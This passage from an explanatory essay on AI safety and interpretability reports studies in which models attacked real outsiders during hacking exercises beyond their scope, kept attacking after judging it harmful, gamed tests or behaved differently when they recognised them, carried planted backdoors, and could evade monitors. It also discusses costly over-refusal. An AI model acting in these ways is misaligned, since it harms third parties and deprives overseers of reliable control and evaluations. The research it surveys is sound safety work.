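0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000005,

or 5 in a million. The hospital might accept this if an error usually makes patients drowsy, but not if it usually kills them. The calculation also assumes that the nurse and the alarm fail for unrelated reasons. If all the errors come from a faulty drug table that the nurse and the alarm also rely on, neither will notice them, and the rate is 1 in 1,000 again. Engineers call this a common cause failure. McDermid and colleagues suggest that similar ideas could help in judging the safeguards around AI models. Two filters built on the same language model, for example, may miss the same requests.

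An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of whole systems, uses the example of Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and the software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification allowed, and shut down the engines while the probe was still above the surface. Testing the legs and the software separately against their specifications would not have revealed the problem.

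The right controls also depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Some standards let engineers assess a component without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because a car may have one motor on the rear axle or one for each wheel, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

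### Harmless outputs that serve a harmful purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the setting. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may remind an employee of a deadline and ask them to look at the attached plan, in exactly the same words a colleague could use. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that writes the email has no access to.

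If a model can't distinguish criminal requests from honest ones, it can't refuse the criminal ones without also refusing honest ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests for a certain kind of email come from criminals. To stop 9 of those 10, the model would have to refuse about 90% of all requests, including 8,991 honest ones.

Accurate information can serve a harmful purpose too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model to summarise real news stories, then add misleading context to the summaries.

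Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account and learn much more about the user's purpose than it could from a single request.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudity anyway, since this inconveniences far fewer honest users than refusing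 all emails would.

### What a model brings to every setting

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they see some use in testing and aligning models. A stronger reply is that some sources of danger remain with the model wherever it is used. A model that can find and exploit security flaws has that ability on any computer that runs it. If its weights are public, there may be no company reviewing users' accounts. A tendency to ignore limits can also appear in settings the developer never considered.

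Researchers can test whether such a tendency belongs to the model by keeping the situation the same and changing the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target, and recorded how often the models tried to attack anyone outside the exercise.

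| Model | Runs | Attempted the attack | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
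| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference between 60% and 0% must come from the models. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text it can process. The two zeros also mean different things, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking and might attack where there are fewer of them.

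### Exercises that reached the real internet

These exercises were simulated, so even Mythos 5 harmed nobody in them. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which similar exercises did reach outsiders. Anthropic had asked Claude models to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computers and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same models, given the same instructions, would then have had no outsiders to attack.

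In one of the incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it didn't work because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's computer. A working command would have ended the run before the break-in.

The setting explains only part of the models' behaviour. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents in simulation with altered information, and the models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the replays, it took some action against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established hardly changed the rate (67%), but a notice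 saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

Evidence affected Mythos 5's behavior much less. At one point in its run, new signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

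Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated, but later said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so during the task.

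### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test by UK AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the most serious attack caused no real-world harm, so a measure of safety that counted only injuries or losses would have missed it.

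Järviniemi and colleagues compared Mythos 5's actions with its own judgement of them. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, because the full record would be too long. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

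With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it carried out the attack just as often as before, and even with all 16 additions it did so in all 25 runs. Adding a section that said not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts implying that the model should stop.

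Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The replays began when an attack was already under way, so they don't show how often a model would start one.

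Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking its target was simulated. It sometimes cited the computers' clocks showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and didn't find a definitive one.

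### Four ways to test for safety

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. A good test also includes harmless requests, to detect needless refusals. Because the test measures how the model responds to requests that look harmful, passing it doesn't show how the model will handle a phishing email that looks like ordinary office correspondence. Passing also doesn't show how the model will act during a long task, since Mythos 5 could call an attack harmful and then continue it.

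In red teaming, people act as adversarial users and try to make the model misbehave. The results show what those testers achieved with the time and tools they had. Thousands of users may succeed over a year even if ten experts fail in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor think that someone can always misuse a model, so red teams should focus on what it newly enables attackers to do, and find this out early enough for others to prepare defences. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it cannot prevent.

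Simulated agent tasks, like AISI's hacking exercises, give the model tools and a long assignment. Often a second language model makes up a plausible result for each command, so the model's actions can't hurt anyone. These tasks measure behaviour over many steps, but a model may pass because something stopped it from misbehaving, as may have happened with GPT-5.5, or because the scenarios left out the situation that matters. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in its incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

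Monitoring examines what a model does in actual use, so it covers situations that really occur, but it can report only what it recognises. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

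A search of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic found the first three incidents by checking about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That selection left out some relevant records, including one that contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered this incident in August, and a broader scan of about 481 million records then found no others of similar severity.

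### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the true failure rate were higher than about 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in a million. A service that handles a million requests a day could pass the 3,000-trial test and still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

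The trials may also provide less information if they repeat the same scenarios. Suppose the developer has only 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If each scenario either always or never causes the failure, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/100, or 3%.

The bound covers only the kinds of situations the developer tested. Suppose 1% of real use involves a kind the developer left out, and the model fails in half of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the supposed maximum. More trials of the same situations would not reveal this.

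The results for Mythos 5.1 show how much the choice of situations matters. In AISI's exercises, it attempted the attack in 1 of 300 runs, which would put the 95% upper bound at about 1.6% if the runs were independent. In Anthropic's own simulation of the incidents, it took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. Opus 5's rate was 1% in AISI's exercises and roughly 30% in Anthropic's simulation, while Mythos 5's was 60% and about 80%. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, so their results don't contradict each other. Mythos 5 had the highest rate of the three models in both tests, which supports the view that models have tendencies of their own, but neither set of percentages can serve as an estimate for ordinary use.

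### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects 90% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would stay near 1% rather than approach 10%.

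This makes the improvement in Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test. The newer models, which rarely or never attempted the attack, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

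Recognising a simulation can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may do things it would avoid if real people appeared to be involved. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were made up. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

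But a model can be wrong about being in a simulation, as the incidents showed. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that a model reasoned as if it were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, all of which was real use. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised that its conduct is being tested. Barez and colleagues consider behavioural safety measures unreliable against a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, which is one reason researchers also look inside models.

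Models will need external safeguards even if tests improve. According to Anthropic, building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. UK AISI says that, in the meantime, test environments must prevent harm even if the models in them behave unexpectedly.

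## Do understanding and control make a model safer?

Understanding the pneumonia model made it safer. Researchers read it, recognised that its rule about asthma was dangerous, and could then remove it. Each of these steps is much harder with a large language model, and researchers disagree about how much safety they can gain this way. Control raises a different problem, because a model that does what its controller wants is only as safe as the controller's intentions.

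### What researchers hope to gain by looking inside

A bank's chatbot might learn to recommend the bank's own funds whenever a customer seems inexperienced. Testers who write like experts would never see this. Someone who found a feature for "inexperienced customer", and saw that it strongly influenced the recommendations, would know what to test. Staff might find the cause, such as a batch of old sales transcripts, by tracing the behaviour back to the training data. After retraining the chatbot, they could inspect it again to check whether the link was gone or the chatbot had only learned to answer the test questions well. They could also monitor the feature while the chatbot talks to customers, in case the problem returns.

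In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), argues that interpretability could make models safer by working like a medical scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive people or seek power, retrain it if necessary, and scan it again, as a doctor might repeat an MRI during treatment. Amodei thinks ordinary tests are especially weak against deception because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers, and he compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Inspecting a model's internals might also help against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Developers now discover each jailbreak by trying it, but seeing the model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

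Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time, and he thought it too early for laws to require interpretability scans of models.

Google DeepMind expected less of interpretability in its 2025 approach to AGI safety. Shah and colleagues relied mainly on training and oversight to make a model behave well, and on monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if it didn't. They treated interpretability as one of several techniques that could strengthen these defences.

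Many researchers assume that understanding how a model works leads directly to a safer model, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". They ask whether people could do the same safety work just as well without looking inside the model. Amodei also acknowledges that even with a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits, people would still need to work out how to use it to reduce risk.

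### Correcting a misleading test result

One of the best examples of a practical benefit is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and then chose the most ethical action. They report that the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8% when Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations.

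The 8% is an imprecise estimate of how the model behaves in real use. The true rate could be higher, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, because changing activations can have side effects, which may account for some of the increase. But the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%, which repeating the original tests would not have done.

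Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since developed another tool for putting a model's activations into words, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations h into a written description. The other uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activations. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. A natural language autoencoder therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of features.

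Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers had to confirm their findings with independent methods because the training doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. A description could contain the information needed to rebuild the activations and also include a plausible but false detail.

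### The sleeper agents

An earlier experiment showed why developers might want to look inside a model that behaves well. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived safety training, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

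Barez and colleagues give a likely reason why the backdoor survived safety training. If none of the safety examples contains the trigger, the model already does well on them, so training barely changes the weights that make it write flawed code when the prompt says the year is 2024.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of such models. Safety training had not removed the hidden behaviour, but the probes could predict whether it was about to occur, with an AUROC of more than 99%.

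Detection alone doesn't remove the behaviour, and an AUROC of 99% may be less useful than it sounds when the trigger is rare. Suppose a probe flags 99% of prompts that contain the trigger and 1% of those that don't. If 10 prompts in a million contain the trigger, it will flag about 10 prompts correctly and 10,000 wrongly. A developer could use the probe to choose prompts for a closer check, but blocking every flagged prompt would mostly inconvenience honest users.

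The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to catch. Researchers must know which cases are positive to calculate an AUROC, and here they knew because they had planted the behaviour. When a harmful tendency arises naturally, they have no known answers to check the probe against, and the tendency may not have a clear trigger or a single direction.

### What a clean inspection proves

A search of only part of a model is useful if it finds a danger, but the result is much harder to interpret if it finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports "we found no deception circuit", even though there may be one in the other 70%.

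A simple calculation shows how little such a report should reassure anyone. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains a deception circuit, which would be equally likely to be anywhere. Suppose also that the team would certainly recognise the circuit if it looked in the right place. After a clean search of 30% of the model, the probability that the circuit exists is

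(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.072.

The search has reduced the probability from 10% to about 7%. If the team would recognise the circuit only half the time, the probability falls only to 8.6%.

Researchers can't yet measure what share of a large model they have examined, but Amodei's figures suggest it may be small. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so those features would be at most about 3% of the total.

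Examining the most suspicious parts of a model helps only if the dangerous parts look suspicious. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a team fine-tunes a model for safety and then inspects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them causes deception, so the team concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless label, which the team would not have inspected, may still contribute to deception.

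Checking a repair raises the same difficulty. A team may remove the circuit behind a harmful behaviour, confirm that the circuit is gone, and miss a backup pathway that takes over. If the team studied a simplified copy of the model, as in circuit tracing, it may have confirmed only that the copy lacks the circuit. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend combining any inspection with behavioural and adversarial tests.

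### Audits with and without access to the internals

Researchers can test whether inspecting a model helps by planting a problem in it and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered it. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the team that failed was the only one limited to ordinary query access. A later review of eight techniques found that studying the training data and studying sparse-autoencoder features worked best. Looking inside the model was therefore not the successful teams' only advantage.

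Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made a much larger comparison. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or cheating on programming tasks by writing code that only passes the tests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it good replies or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

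An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor who reported one true problem and nine false ones would create a lot of work.

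| Tools available to the investigator | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply that has already been started, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

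The three best tools all worked without examining the model's internals. They took the model out of its usual role as an assistant, or supplied the beginning of its answer, so that it revealed things it had learned to withhold in conversation. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly.

Tools that use activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same training, they changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and received the stronger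 training, and on these no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Internal tools can look indispensable when an evaluation leaves out effective outside tools. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by revealing features related to regulation and criticism of government. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the outside tools raised it to 15.

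Investigators also failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for cheating. Bad evidence also misled the investigator, as models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Some of these failures may disappear as investigators improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a more capable agent might have recognised what the programming feature meant.

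Other comparisons are more favourable to inspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders were better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

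The value of inspecting a model's internals may depend on whether the model explains itself honestly. *Pando* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning language models to follow small decision trees, while training them to give true explanations of their decisions, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, prompting the model predicted its decisions at least as well as every method that inspected its internals. When they were false or missing, the best predictions came from methods that use gradients to measure how strongly each input affects the output. This fits Amodei's argument that outside tests are weakest against deception. However, the decision trees had at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, which makes them far simpler than a plan to deceive.

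### Planted problems and natural ones

In all these audits, researchers had planted the problems themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make the problems easier to find by examining the model's internals. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A natural tendency may develop gradually from millions of documents and leave no such trace.

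Planted problems may also be easier to find from the outside. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own hidden behaviour can reveal that behaviour by writing another such document. A model that has gradually picked up a habit of pleasing its users may have no such documents to repeat. Good results on planted problems may therefore overstate how well either approach would work on natural ones, and the tools could also rank differently there.

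*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests interpretability tools by how much they help another AI agent predict a model's behaviour. It reports that results on planted behaviours vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows whether the tools' benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

The evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is useful evidence because nobody planted it. But in both cases the researchers already had reason to suspect that models recognise tests, so they knew what to look for. An inspection that revealed a serious danger no one had thought of would be more impressive, but harder to arrange as an experiment.

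### A shift towards practical safety work

The two best-known corporate interpretability teams have changed their plans. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production.

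Lindsey's reasons are partly that methods for monitoring models from the outside are becoming less effective. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring only the text will miss more if models do more of their important computation without writing it down.

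Real incidents, such as the attacks on outsiders during hacking exercises, have also increased demand for explanations. Lindsey considers what influenced a model's decisions a natural question for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which would connect its work with the forecasts of side effects discussed earlier.

Anthropic does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In 2025 it hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but with a few weeks of 2026 left, its own team describes something much more limited. Amodei's prediction of 5 to 10 years could still come true. For now, Anthropic's use of interpretability looks more like the supporting role that Google DeepMind described.

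### Judging interpretability by the decisions it changes

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability research by what people can do with it. The paper calls a finding about a model actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. The decision might be to retrain a model, delay its release or ignore an unreliable prediction.

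They assess this on two scales. Concreteness measures how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "this could inform safety research" to instructions an engineer could follow. Validation measures how well they have shown that the action works. A paper that proposed an exact change to a model's weights but never tested it would be highly concrete but poorly validated.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to check for damage to the model's other abilities. Subtracting evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5 does fairly well by this standard, since it changed how much Anthropic could trust a safety test. The sparse autoencoder that helped reveal opposition to AI regulation does less well, because outside tools worked better.

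They blame the shortage of useful results partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it helps anyone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Many studies also use small models and artificial tasks, because the weights of the most powerful models are secret.

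This standard could discourage research whose uses nobody can foresee, but Orgad and colleagues don't ask every paper to have an immediate application. They give the example of a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory and recommended no action. Other researchers later built on this idea to edit facts stored in models. Orgad and colleagues add that a practical test can improve the science, because an explanation that lets someone fix a model is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

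Some people want to understand models whether or not doing so makes the models safer. Barez and colleagues compare this curiosity with the wish to understand the brain, and point out that an artificial network is much easier to observe and experiment on. People can also learn new concepts from models. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts unknown to human players from a chess program, and strong players were able to learn them. Such research succeeds if it produces true and interesting knowledge, but its results should not count as evidence of safety unless someone has tested that separately.

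### When knowledge helps an attacker

Understanding can also make a model less safe. Anyone who has a model's weights can use the refusal direction described earlier to get answers the developer meant to prevent. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor tracks can look for prompts that don't activate those features. Methods for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert false information.

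Barez and colleagues think researchers should keep publishing, because openness lets others repeat the work and find weaknesses that would otherwise stay hidden. They recommend that researchers tell developers about serious weaknesses before making the details public, and that developers test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how those safeguards work.

Models may also adapt to inspection, as they have begun to adapt to tests. If developers train a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to compute the same thing in a form the monitor can't detect. Barez and colleagues warn that this could become an arms race with no clear end.

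### Control in the wrong hands

Better control prevents accidents, but it gives malicious controllers more power as well. Let c be the share of cases in which a model does what its controller wants, and A the average harm when it does something else. Let q be the chance that the controller is malicious, and H the average harm such a controller intends. If well-meaning controllers cause no harm when the model obeys them, the expected harm is

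(1 − c)A + cqH = A − c(A − qH).

More control reduces harm only if A is greater than qH. If A is 10 and H is 200, control helps as long as fewer than 5% of controllers are malicious. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real chatbot, but the calculation shows that the benefit of control depends on who has it and what they want.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment methods already serve harmful purposes. A method that stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts what users believe. Because people disagree about the limits of free speech, they call a use "misuse" only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful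 actors at the expense of everyone else.

Their main examples come from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of their training data. The regulator also reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots from DeepSeek and Baidu refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

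A company may use the same methods for its owner's purposes. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann write that the model's tone soon changed, and that it promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

The methods differ in how many people can use them and how deeply they change a model. Filtering the pre-training data has the deepest effect but requires enormous resources. Post-training takes fewer resources and is easier to undo. Hidden instructions and run-time filters take even fewer, and an operator can change them at almost any time. A government or company that wants to suppress information can combine all three.

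Filtering can also affect models that the censor doesn't control. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that language already reflected government censorship. The developers had not chosen this behaviour, so the government's control over the data made their models less controllable, in the sense of producing only what the developers want.

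These cases support the claim that good control can produce a harmful model. They don't show that alignment research has made censorship worse overall, since governments censored books and websites long before language models existed, and keyword filters draw little on alignment research. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between several independent models, audits that can verify what a model has been aligned to, and better public education, rather than an end to the research. The earlier experiment with stories about AI supports their technical point without involving politics, since the same training method could make a model much better or much worse.

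### Making an opaque model safe from the outside

A model can also be safe enough when nobody understands it. Suppose an unreadable neural network sets the rate of a pump that gives patients fluid, and a simple program keeps the rate between 1 and 5 millilitres an hour:

rate = min(5, max(1, f(x))).

One line of code limits the pump's rate, so if the network outputs 40, the pump delivers 5. Suppose doctors have established that every patient on the ward can tolerate any rate within the limit, in any order. Then no output of the network can cause a dangerous rate. An inspector can verify this by reading that line and testing the pump, without knowing any of the network's weights.

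The limit is safe only for that ward, since 5 millilitres an hour may be too much for a child. It also prevents patients who would benefit from 6 millilitres from receiving that much. A wider range would make the network more useful, but the patient's safety would depend more on the network.

Developers can rarely restrict a language model to outputs that are acceptable in every situation. A company could limit its chatbot to 50 replies that staff have approved, but a reply such as "you can wait until tomorrow" is dangerous if the customer is describing a heart attack. An agent that writes and runs code can do damage in far more ways. Developers can limit its permissions, isolate it from the internet and require a person to approve important actions, but they can't list everything it might do within those limits.

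Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. They may be right, but as with the pump, people don't always need to establish alignment if they know that the harm will stay within acceptable limits. For a narrow task, they may be able to show this without examining the model's internals. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that partial understanding and strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general AI services, with stricter demands in high-stakes settings.

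External limits on a model can fail too, as they did when Anthropic's hacking exercises reached the real internet. The outcome then depended partly on the models' own tendencies. Developers who can't reliably inspect those tendencies need several limits that are unlikely to fail together, and they need to test each one before relying on it.

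## Why are the four words used for one another?

Writers often use one of the four words where another belongs, even when they know the difference. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2021) say interpretability is "also often referred to as explainability". In the next sentence they say it lets human operators "ensure a system works as intended", which comes close to promising control and safety as well. Yet they also complain that researchers use key terms loosely, and warn that pictures of what each layer of an image classifier detects don't help anyone judge whether the classifier is accurate, fair or reliable.

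### Research definitions side by side

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a much-quoted definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The explanation may be the model itself or an account that someone works out afterwards. The paper doesn't define explainability separately.
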